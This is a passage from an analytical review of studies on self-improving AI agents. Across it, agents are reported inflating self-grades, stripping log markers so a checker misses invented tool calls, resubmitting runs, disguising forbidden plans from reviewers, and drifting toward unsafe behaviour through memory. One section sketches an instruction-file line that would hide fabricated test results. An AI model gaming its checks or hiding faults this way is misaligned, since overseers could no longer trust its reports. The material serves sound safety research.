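where each θ is either +1 or −1. The program starts with the wrong values and rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the values change to the correct ones, and if it steps on the square that holds a value, that value flips. An ordinary reward-maximising agent that plans optimally sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike. That gives it the highest number, though it isn't what the user wanted.

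Making the agent judge its plans by the current reward function stops it from flipping the values, but it may still prevent the user from correcting a mistake in that function. If the agent takes into account that a changed function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. Similarly, if an owner locks a loop's scoring program in a way that also keeps the owner out, any error in the program will remain.

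Tampering with the input to the reward function, which in a self-improvement loop is the trace, needs separate remedies. Putting the scoring program in read-only storage removes the path through the scorer but leaves the path through the agent's own reports. The method has an acknowledged limit. It can rule out an incentive of that kind when the path is missing, but if the path exists, it shows only that the incentive is possible. Whether a real model follows the path has to be tested.

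### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested this directly in 2025, with the two small models described earlier. Their theory assumes that one action is always available and yields the maximum reward of 1 whatever the state of the work, while honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. Taking the manipulative action at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to future reward, while doing honest work once and then acting optimally is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so manipulation yields more reward whatever the value of γ, and its advantage is largest on tasks where honest work scores badly.

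The experiment compared three training conditions:

- in Control, the model answered and received a reward from an external measure of accuracy
- in Honest, it also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade
- in Selfgrade, the grade was the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward (or from chance). Besides the arithmetic and news summaries, the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Training ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples of each task, and after each round it made outputs with a higher-than-usual reward more likely.

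The main result is grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. On film reviews, it was only about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In Honest, it was close to zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic, where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

The 0.55 needs some care because "accuracy" on summaries was a ROUGE score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary can score low on it. Part of the apparent overconfidence in Honest may therefore be a mismatch between two scales. The extra 0.37 in Selfgrade is harder to explain this way, particularly as Llama's accuracy on summaries was also much lower there than in Control.

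This is good evidence that the incentive can change behaviour in small models when the model completely controls its score. An instruction-editing loop leaves the weights alone and usually gives the model less direct control over its score than grading itself would. The selection step is similar, though, because training strengthened whatever came before a high grade, much as a loop keeps whatever comes before a high score. Neither process requires the model to have planned anything. Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive at this scale. They warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it understood that they affect its deployment.

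### Qualities that the score leaves out

An agent doesn't need to touch its score to be led astray by it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result from the economics of employment, which Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991. Workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones that their employer can measure. In the AI version, good work has N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K, with K smaller than N. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among them. The owner values quality i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

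λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it doesn't cover

where λ, between 0 and 1, says how far the agent follows the score and not the owner's wishes. With diminishing returns to effort, the agent underinvests in the qualities outside the evaluation, and the owner is always worse off than with the ideal allocation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the owner cares equally about correct code and accurate reports, the evaluation covers only the code, λ is one half, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. Out of 100 units of effort, the agent spends 80 on code and 20 on reports, while the owner would have chosen 50 and 50. Total quality is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of about 5%. The theorem guarantees that there is a loss but doesn't determine how large it is.

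It also assumes that the overall score doesn't weight every quality as the owner does. Wang and Huang argue that a single score can't solve the problem, because one number compresses all N qualities and covers only one direction of improvement. But if the score used the owner's exact weights, an agent that maximised it would do what the owner wants. The damage comes from qualities that have no effect on the score, or the wrong effect, not from the score being a single number. In practice nobody knows how to write down the perfect score, so the conclusion is still plausible, but it is less mathematically certain than the paper suggests.

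The second result is more relevant to agents that extend themselves. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and pairs of tools add more because the agent can combine them wrongly. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 20 tools give at least 210. Two checks per tool would then cover at most 36% of the qualities with 10 tools and 19% with 20. As a self-improving agent keeps adding tools, the share of qualities checked will fall unless someone adds checks much faster than the agent adds tools. Wang and Huang propose testing this by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether it does worse on the unmeasured qualities.

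All of that concerns a fixed evaluation. The paper also describes a "Campbell regime", in which a capable enough agent puts some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Past some level of capability, the owner might be worse off with a more capable agent. This is a conjecture that assumes evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and the paper describes its analysis as incomplete. The definition also excludes changes to the evaluator's code. An edit that makes traces harder to judge could be an example of the Campbell regime, but neither part of the theory covers an edit that overwrites the score.

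### A lineage in which reward hacking fell

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* found that reward hacking became less common over a long self-improvement run, the opposite of what we would expect if selection and incentives both push towards inflated scores. The agents wrote kernels, small programs for graphics chips, and tried to make them fast in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into real training runs for three kinds of model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation, but crashed in the training run or kept less than half of the speed-up. The rates given earlier, 55%, 39% and 32% for successive versions of the agent, correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of 38 combinations of kernel and training run. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

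If the combinations were independent, the drop from 55% to 32% would be about twice its standard error, so it is probably not luck, though the evidence isn't overwhelming. The final version and the human-designed agent differ by only three combinations, which could easily be chance. An agent would also lower its hack rate by producing fewer kernels that pass the 1.02 mark, since a kernel with no speed-up can't count as a hack.

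How the loop chose agents may explain some of the drop. While an agent works on a task, it sees a public score. The outer loop ignores that score and ranks agents by a private grade, computed from held-out data that the agent can't see. Exploiting quirks of the public score doesn't improve an agent's private grade unless the quirks carry over. In the selection model, the private grade has a smaller c. Over three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that the loop graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A loop that selected on the public score might have kept some of them.

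Other features probably helped. The selection tasks came from three different families, so a trick that worked on one family would add little to the average. Every agent had the same budget per task, and no rewrite could change the outer loop's rule for picking the winner.

The run lasted eight days and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Some added safeguards to the agent. One safeguard was a plain-language instruction in every prompt for writing code, reminding the model that a private test would score its solution and that it should prefer approaches that generalise. The researchers suggest only that such safeguards may account for the reduced hacking. They report no comparison run that selected on the public score, so the private grade is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation. At least one safeguard, a rule for discounting suspiciously high scores, never changed which solution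 the agent picked when the researchers replayed it on later runs.

The authors make no claim that the final agent is safe, and it still hacked nearly a third of the combinations.

The held-out scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. The authors present the patch as the agent repairing a fault it might have exploited, which seems fair. But it also means a rewrite could affect part of the grading that was supposed to be out of reach. If the patch raised the grade for that task, some of the overall rise in the private grade, from 0.703 to 0.778, came from better measurement rather than better research. As with the faulty billing alarm, scoring the original agent again with the repaired script would test this.

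## Have real self-improving systems hidden faults instead of fixing them?

At least one has, and its developers published the code change that did it. How often this happens is much less certain. Published rates of tampering or cheating range from 2.4% to 84.6%, but they measure different things.

### The missing markers

The documented case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own codebase. The fault was in the model behind it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long and filled up with earlier tool calls, the model tended to stop calling tools and instead write an imaginary call and result as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues give an example from work on Django, a Python framework for websites. The model had run no tests, but it produced a log of six tests that all passed in 0.001 seconds, explained what each had verified, and declared the problem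 fixed. Sakana AI, which employs three of the researchers, adds on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such logs became part of the agent's later input, so it carried on as though its code had passed.

The researchers set up a separate run of 150 iterations to see whether the agent could cure this fault. Each new variant attempted only three tasks from SWE-bench, because a variant that invents tool calls in one task will probably do so in others. For each task, the score had two parts:

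- up to one point for a log without invented tool calls
- a second point, available only if the log was clean, for using tools in every call to the model.

The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

To detect invented tool calls, the harness wrote markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitates such a log tends to copy the markers too, so the checking program searched the model's own text for markers and treated any it found as a sign of imitation. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from it while it edited its code. They report, without figures, that cheating was more frequent when they left those functions visible.

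One variant, number 114, reached the perfect score after only two modifications. The second of these changed how the harness logged a tool call. In simplified form:

```
before:  [marker] tool name   [marker] input   [marker] result
after:   tool_invocation: { name, input, result }
```

The new log holds the same information in a tidier format, and a comment in the code describes the change that way. But without markers in the log, the model had none to copy, and the checking program could no longer detect an invented call. Zhang and colleagues report that the variant had not solved the underlying problem. They don't explain how it earned the second point on every task, when that point was supposed to depend on real tool use.

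The researchers noticed the change because the system records every edit and the earlier versions it came from. Sakana AI writes that the agent removed the markers "in some cases", though the paper documents only this one.

This case is a clear example of a cosmetic edit. The score rose to its maximum while the fault remained, and neither the instruction nor the hidden checker prevented it. The code is public, so readers can check what changed for themselves. The case is much weaker evidence about motive. A programmer who wanted cleaner logs might have made the same change without thinking about the score, although it would still have broken the instruction. We also can't tell how common such edits are, because the paper doesn't say how many of the 150 iterations produced one. The setting was also narrow, with Python code, a model from 2024, and a score designed around a single fault.

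The runner-up, variant 96, scored 1.67. If each task earned whole points, that is five points out of six, one short of first place. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution without any cheating, but it may be a mixture of the two. Deleting a false test result stops the agent from relying on it later, but it also removes the text that the checker searches for, so the score could rise even if the agent ran no more tests than before. Counting the tests that each variant ran would separate the two effects.

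### Five roles and seven obligations

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the agent's changes from their main experiments themselves and found that these focused primarily on coding ability. Wang and colleagues, who were outside researchers, later examined the published records and reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They looked for edits that break an integrity condition, a rule that the loop depends on for its results to be trustworthy. They treated all the edits in one iteration as a single change, and counted it as a finding only if there was evidence that this particular change had broken an identifiable condition.

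Each finding gets two labels. The first is the role of the affected operation in the loop:

- execution, which loads and runs a variant
- evaluation, which turns its output into scores
- selection, which decides what to keep
- recording, which writes down versions, results and decisions
- propagation, which hands variants, records or memory to later iterations.

The second label names the broken obligation. The table gives the seven obligations with an invented breach of each.

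| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it | Counting an answer as correct because it is long |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for | Saving an accuracy of 0.6 as 1.0 |
| Procedural integrity | A step follows the procedure that governs it | Allowing five attempts where the rules allow one |
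| Authorization and access boundaries | The agent stays within what it may do and read | Opening the file of answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its contents | Rewriting a locked test |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the version that produced it | Giving a new variant its parent's score |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving crashed tasks out of the average |

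The labels can be hard to assign even when all the facts are known. The edit behind variant 114 clearly belongs under recording, but which obligation it broke is debatable. The new log was accurate, so representational fidelity arguably held. One could say that the edit broke measurement validity, because a clean result no longer meant that the agent had called its tools, or that it altered a protected object, because the instructions had put the markers off limits.

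### Planting known cases

Before auditing real runs, Wang and colleagues needed to know how well a language model can spot tampering. Real changes have no verified labels, so the researchers planted cases. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflow programs, and reconstructed each change along with the earlier versions of the files. A model called GPT 5.6 Sol then inserted one to five pairs of edits into each change. In every pair, one edit broke a specified obligation, and the other sat in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose without breaking it.

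With this method, the labels are known from the start. Because GPT 5.6 Sol wrote both edits in each pair, an auditor can't easily succeed by recognising its writing style. A simple word-based classifier trained on the corpus got 56.2% of cases right, compared with 49.6% for random guessing, so the wording alone is a weak clue to the label.

The auditors faced two tasks. In classification, with 1,765 samples, they judged a piece of code that the researchers had pointed out. In localization, with 1,801 samples, they had to find the tampered lines themselves, which is closer to a real audit. A selection of the results:

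| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits found | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost of localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on the corpus | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The share of tampered edits a model finds isn't enough by itself to judge how well it detects tampering. The trained Qwen model found most of them because it flagged nearly every edit. Gemini wrongly flagged almost no edits but missed three quarters of the tampering.

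The researchers chose GPT 5.6 Luna for the real audit because it was cheap and reasonably accurate, but it was much less reliable at explaining what was wrong. It named the correct role for 40.2% of the planted edits and the correct obligation for 46.0%, with missed edits counted as errors. Among the edits it found, the figures were roughly 54% and 61%.

### What the audit found in real runs

Luna then read the published records of five systems. Besides the three already mentioned, these were ADAS, in which a model writes new agent designs as code, and ScientistOne, which does automated research. ScientistOne doesn't rewrite its own harness, but Wang and colleagues included it as a borderline case because its agents edit task files and shared settings.

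| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over several runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that tampering is widespread. Some of these findings could be false alarms, so we need to estimate how many before accepting the percentages.

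Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted benign edits. Suppose that the same rate applies to ordinary edits, that errors are independent of one another, and that an iteration contains ten harmless edits. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

So Luna would flag 48% of clean iterations, well above the rates reported for ScientistOne and AFlow and not very far below the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

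The same calculation can estimate how many harmless edits per iteration would produce each system's percentage without any tampering. It would take about three for AFlow's 18.3%, five or six for ScientistOne's 29.6%, 15 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, about 20 for HyperAgents and about 29 for ADAS. How plausible these numbers are depends on how large a typical change is and what counts as one edit.

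We can also estimate the true rate of tampering for the Darwin Gödel Machine if we assume every tampered iteration contains exactly one tampered edit and Luna finds 74.9% of those edits. With five edits per iteration, a reported rate of 63.1% implies that about 67% of iterations contain tampering. With ten edits the estimate is 40%, and with 15 it is 3%. We therefore can't determine from the published error rates whether tampering in this system is common or rare.

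The assumption of independent errors doesn't fit all the data, however. ADAS averaged 1.12 findings per iteration. If these were scattered at random, about a third of iterations would have none, but only 15% did. For HyperAgents, 26% of iterations had none, compared with the 39% expected from random scatter. Something seems to recur from one iteration to the next. It could be tampering that the system repeats, or a harmless feature of the code that Luna flags every time.

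The 6.3% could be too high or too low. The planted benign edits were designed to closely resemble tampered ones, so they probably look more suspicious than an ordinary change to, say, a file viewer. But real changes are messier than planted ones, which may make them easier to misread. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The share that held up would be more informative than any of the arithmetic above, but their main text doesn't give it.

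### Tampering without gaming

Even a perfectly accurate auditor wouldn't have measured how often agents game their scores. Wang and colleagues in one place describe tampering as raising measured performance without a matching gain in capability, but they deliberately chose labels that don't depend on the model's intent or on whether the change helped the variant. An edit that attaches a result to the wrong version, which many programmers would call a bug, counts as tampering even if it lowers the score.

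That makes it hard to use these rates as evidence of cosmetic edits. Some breaches of representational fidelity, such as overwriting the accuracy with 1.0, would certainly count as cosmetic, but others might leave the score unchanged. Telling them apart would require undoing each flagged edit and scoring the variant again.

The kinds of finding differ between systems. Evaluation accounts for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, execution for 42% in ADAS, and provenance for 48% in AFlow. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of findings, or about 50, concern recording, and the most common broken obligations there are representational fidelity (27%) and completeness (22%). The missing markers also concerned recording, but the marker edit is probably not among those 50, because Wang and colleagues audited the systems' main runs. These shares are also uncertain because Luna gets the role wrong for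 nearly half of the planted edits it finds. The shares for the smaller samples are even less reliable, since ScientistOne's largest, 41% for execution, represents seven findings.

### Do the flagged edits survive?

For four of the systems, Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent and counted the findings it still carried. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits from the first ten iterations stayed in place through runs of 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow and ScientistOne, which ran for at most 20 iterations, accumulated far fewer findings, and several of AFlow's final agents had none.

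This supports the claim that a loop passes on its early mistakes, but it doesn't establish that selection prefers tampered variants, which the theory in the previous section would predict. At the average rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine, three changes would contain about 3.5 findings, and in HyperAgents five or six changes would contain 5.2. If the winning agents descend from more changes than that, their ancestry has fewer findings per change than average. Comparing the winning lineage with the branches that died out would be more informative.

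False alarms persist too. If Luna wrongly flags a harmless edit in the fifth iteration, every descendant that keeps the edit keeps that finding for the rest of the run.

### Cheating by automated researchers

A study from Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a far lower rate of misbehaviour, using a narrower definition. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and excessive agreement with the user. The agents were improving other, mostly much smaller models and could not rewrite their own harness through this work, but they were trying to raise a score over many rounds, so they had a similar incentive to cheat.

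After the runs, a monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every suspicious record in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%:

- 26 resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would produce a higher score
- 10 built training data that copied the format of the benchmark while trying to get past the program that checks the code
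- 8 disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer.

These add up to 44 because some attempts belong to more than one category. One agent justified its repeated submissions by calling the score "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Repeated submission is the closest of the three to a cosmetic improvement, since the score may rise while the trained model stays equally good. Unlike with the missing markers, though, a rerun usually wouldn't reproduce the improvement.

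None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the loop produced real improvements despite the cheating.

The gap between 2.4% and 84.6% is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's agents were more honest than ADAS. Chen and colleagues counted attempts to get around the rules, often with written reasoning that revealed the purpose, whereas Wang and colleagues counted broken conditions regardless of purpose. The systems also had different opportunities to break the rules. In the Anthropic study, a separate program did the scoring, the agents never saw the test examples, and a reviewing program, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to approve their code before it ran.

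The 2.4% figure is probably too low, because a monitor misses some cases, and this one relied on the same model that powered the agents. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the scoring. It is also hard to predict when an agent will cheat. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an online discussion of similar experiments, reports that models told to raise a score sometimes cheat openly and sometimes don't, with no obvious pattern.

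### Learning from ratings

An agent can also go wrong through its memory, without changing any code or breaking any rule about its records. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save notes on past work and consult them later. In one experiment, a simulated customer-service agent based on the model Qwen2.5-72B dealt with users for 100 rounds and remembered how they had rated it. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable at first, then deteriorated sharply at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

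This is a single simulated run with ten test requests at each point, so the sudden drop might look different in another run. The researchers also built a larger test of 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a hand-written history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one medical case the history favoured reassurance, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Of the seven models tested, leading ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro followed the misleading history in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the history, no model acted against those interests in any case.

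The comparison with zero is strong evidence that the stored history caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the 60% measures how easily a model follows a misleading record, not how often a working agent would build up such a record on its own. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

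Handing out refunds for ratings isn't a cosmetic edit in the strict sense. The agent really does behave differently, and the customer may really be happier, but the business loses money. It resembles the case of qualities that the score leaves out. The same study contains a more drastic example. A coding agent called SE-Agent worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and distilled its experience into written strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write malicious software. Before it had any strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4%. The strategies came from ordinary programming tasks, and no one had selected them for their effect on refusals. (The researchers compared only an agent with strategies and one without, so part of the effect might come from the extra programming text and not from anything specific that the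 strategies recommend.)

AFlow had the lowest rate of tampering in the audit. Shao and colleagues used it to optimise a workflow for programming problems, then gave the workflow the same kind of malicious request. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The optimised workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one, which for these requests was often the most harmful. These runs were different from those in the audit, so the two results can't be compared directly. But they suggest that a loop can keep accurate records while the agent gets worse at something that nobody is scoring.

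### Plain-language instruction files

None of these studies documents an agent that hid a fault by editing a plain-language instruction file. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers by changing Python code, and Luna's audit also examined code changes. SE-Agent's strategies and the memories of refunds are the closest evidence, since both are text that a model reads before it acts. They show that accumulated text can worsen an agent's behaviour, but in neither case did the text conceal the problem.

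The agent could also hide invented test results without changing the logging code, by adding a line to its instructions such as "Keep log formatting out of your messages." A model that followed this line might still invent test results, but it would no longer copy the markers into its text, so the checking program would find nothing. The line also looks like ordinary style advice, so someone reviewing the file could easily overlook it.

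## Can an agent that writes its own tests tell whether it has improved?

Suppose an agent maintains both billing code and its tests. It changes how discounts work, updates the tests to match, and every test passes. If the agent misunderstood the discount rules, it has put the same mistake in the code and the tests, possibly in good faith, and rerunning the tests won't reveal it.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent rewrites a program and its tests together for many rounds. The programs are code for playing video games, so any lesson for plain-language instruction files is indirect.

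### Ten rounds of editing

The agent had to write a program that plays an Atari game. It started with a weak program and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, it read both files and the test results, then submitted new versions of both files. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests that passed.

The researchers measured real play separately, over 30 complete games per program, and never showed the agent the result. They also altered the game in ways the agent couldn't observe, such as making the game sometimes repeat the previous action.

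In the basic condition the loop accepted every new version. Seven models and five games gave 35 final programs. All of them had a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 played worse than a program that presses buttons at random. GPT-5.5 awarded itself a perfect score in every game:

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program | Its self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
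| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 1.00 |

The count of 15 overstates the problem, because six of those programs played Pong and lost every point, and random play in Pong loses nearly every point too. The model Qwen3.6-Plus was below random in all five games. Excluding Pong and Qwen3.6-Plus leaves 24 programs, of which five were worse than random.

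More seriously, the self-score barely tracked performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini-3-Flash wrote the best program, with 1,572 points, but had the lowest self-score of the seven models, 0.81. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program had a self-score of 0.97 but scored only 204 points, well below random play.

Part of this gap comes from repeated button presses, which the agent couldn't have tested for because it didn't know about them. The condition is reasonable, since real deployment also brings surprises. But scoring each program in the unaltered game as well would show how much of the gap comes from bad tests and how much from unfamiliar conditions.

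### Losing a good program

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways such an agent can fail. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a useful program, but its tests pass, so it has little reason to keep looking. In a failure to retain, it finds a useful program but loses it in later edits, as its tests change to accept the new version's mistakes.

One unprotected run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Breakout shows the second kind. The program's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The share of passing tests stayed near 100% throughout, so the agent had no sign of the losses or the recovery.

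The two failures need different remedies. A gate that compares each new version with the current one can stop the agent from losing a good program, but it can't help the agent find one.

### How much can visible evidence reveal?

A gate that relies on the evidence the agent sees can make two kinds of error. It can reject a version that is no worse than the current one, with probability α, or accept a version that is worse, with probability β. Guo and colleagues give a lower limit on the sum:

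α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

P₊ is the probability distribution of the visible evidence when the new version is no worse, and P₋ is the distribution when it is worse. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The reasoning is short. Let A be the set of all evidence that makes the gate accept. Then α = 1 − P₊(A) and β = P₋(A), so

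α + β = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)]

and the difference in brackets can't be larger than TV.

As an invented example, suppose the gate's only information is whether all of the agent's tests pass. They all pass for 95% of the versions that are no worse and for 90% of the versions that are worse. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. Accepting whenever all tests pass reaches that limit, because the gate rejects 5% of the versions that are no worse (α = 0.05) and accepts 90% of the worse ones (β = 0.90). This is scarcely better than tossing a coin, which gives a total of 1. Now suppose a separate audit passes 90% of the versions that are no worse but only 20% of the worse ones. A gate that follows the audit has α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, a total of 0.30.

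The inequality shows what follows if an agent's own evidence is uninformative, but doesn't prove that it is, as the paper acknowledges. The result also depends on what counts as evidence. The agent can read the program's code, and under fixed, known playing conditions the code determines whether a version is worse. In that case the two distributions don't overlap, TV is 1, and the lower bound on the errors drops to zero. A perfect gate would then exist in principle, though computing its decision might take as much effort as playing all the games. The bound matters when the gate uses only test scores or the agent doesn't know the conditions in which its program will run. Both were true in the Atari experiment.

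### A hidden audit

The paper's remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent still writes and uses its own tests, but they no longer decide which version survives. One round works like this:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and the harness rejects them at once if they fail basic validity checks.
2. The harness runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score, which has no influence on the decision.
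3. It runs the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games, several times each. Call the average scores b for the current program and c for the new one.
4. It accepts the new version if c ≥ b − δ, where the slack δ allows for luck.
5. If it rejects the new version, it restores the old program and the old tests.
6. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject".

The slack formula is

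δ = max(δ_min, ρ × |b|)

where ρ is a fixed fraction and δ_min a fixed minimum. With ρ = 10% and δ_min = 0.5, figures chosen here for illustration, a current program that averages 14 points has a slack of 1.4, so a new version needs at least 12.6. The minimum matters when b is close to zero and 10% of it would leave no room for luck.

The audit is an ordinary scoring program, with no model or person as judge. Its hidden games are separate from both the agent's tests and the researchers' final evaluation. The agent can't pick easy games because the harness fixes them, and it can't tune its program precisely to them because it sees neither the games nor the scores. Restoring the tests along with the program prevents tests written for a rejected version from guiding later edits.

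The slack lets losses accumulate, because each accepted version may be up to 10% worse than the one before it and then becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Ten consecutive 10% drops would leave about 35% of the original score (0.9¹⁰) without a single rejection. Comparing each new version with the best one so far, as well as with the current one, would prevent this.

### Stricter tests and leaked scores

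The table compares SEAL with four weaker forms of protection on Breakout, using the average real score over three runs. The first let the agent make its tests stricter but never weaker. The second required the agent's check to show that the new program beat a trivial one. The third, the self-test gate, used the agent's own tests to accept or reject the new version and restored the old one after a rejection. The fourth was SEAL with the audit scores revealed to the agent.

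| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial program | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
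| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Four of the six models did worse with a rule requiring stricter tests or a win over a trivial program than with no protection. An agent can keep writing stricter tests for situations that rarely come up in the game, and almost any program beats a trivial one. Neither rule requires the new program to be at least as good as the one it replaces.

SEAL had the highest average for every model, though it tied for first with DeepSeek. Individual runs varied widely. Doubao's three SEAL runs averaged 35.1 but spanned 52 points, and its unprotected runs spanned nearly 36, so Doubao's results are weak evidence on their own.

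Revealing the audit scores lowered the average for five of the six models and did not help the sixth. If revealing them made no difference, all five averages would fall by chance only about one time in 32. The size of the harm is less certain, because Doubao accounts for most of it. The average across all six models drops from 21.5 to 15.4, but without Doubao it drops only from 18.8 to 15.9. The agents probably did worse because they began to tune their programs to the revealed scores, in line with Goodhart's law.

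### How much of the gain comes from rollback?

The table above has a weakness that Guo and colleagues point out themselves. The agents didn't make the same number of proposals in every condition, so SEAL might have benefited from extra attempts. They therefore ran a smaller comparison on Breakout with four models and an equal number of proposals. On average:

| Condition | Best real score reached | Final real score | Proposals rejected |
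|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.6 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Self-test gate | 14.4 | 13.9 | 4 |
| SEAL | 15.7 | 15.4 | 6.8 |

SEAL doubled the final score, a gain of 7.7 points. A gate based on the agent's own tests gained 6.2 points, about 80% as much. Both can restore the old version, so rollback may explain most of the improvement.

Most of SEAL's remaining 1.5-point lead comes from having found a slightly better program, so it isn't clear evidence that a hidden audit retains good programs better. After reaching their best scores, the self-test gate lost only 0.5 points on average and SEAL lost 0.4. A gate can influence which programs the agent finds, since it determines which version the agent edits next, but luck could produce the same difference in a pilot this small.

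One possible reason unreliable tests make a useful gate is that rejecting edits helps, even at random, when most edits to a good program do harm. Comparing the self-test gate with one that rejects the same number of proposals at random would test this. The self-test gate's benefit also varies between comparisons. In the larger comparison, the five models that finished averaged 9.6 with the gate and 9.8 without protection. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with the gate in that comparison and 19.9 in this one.

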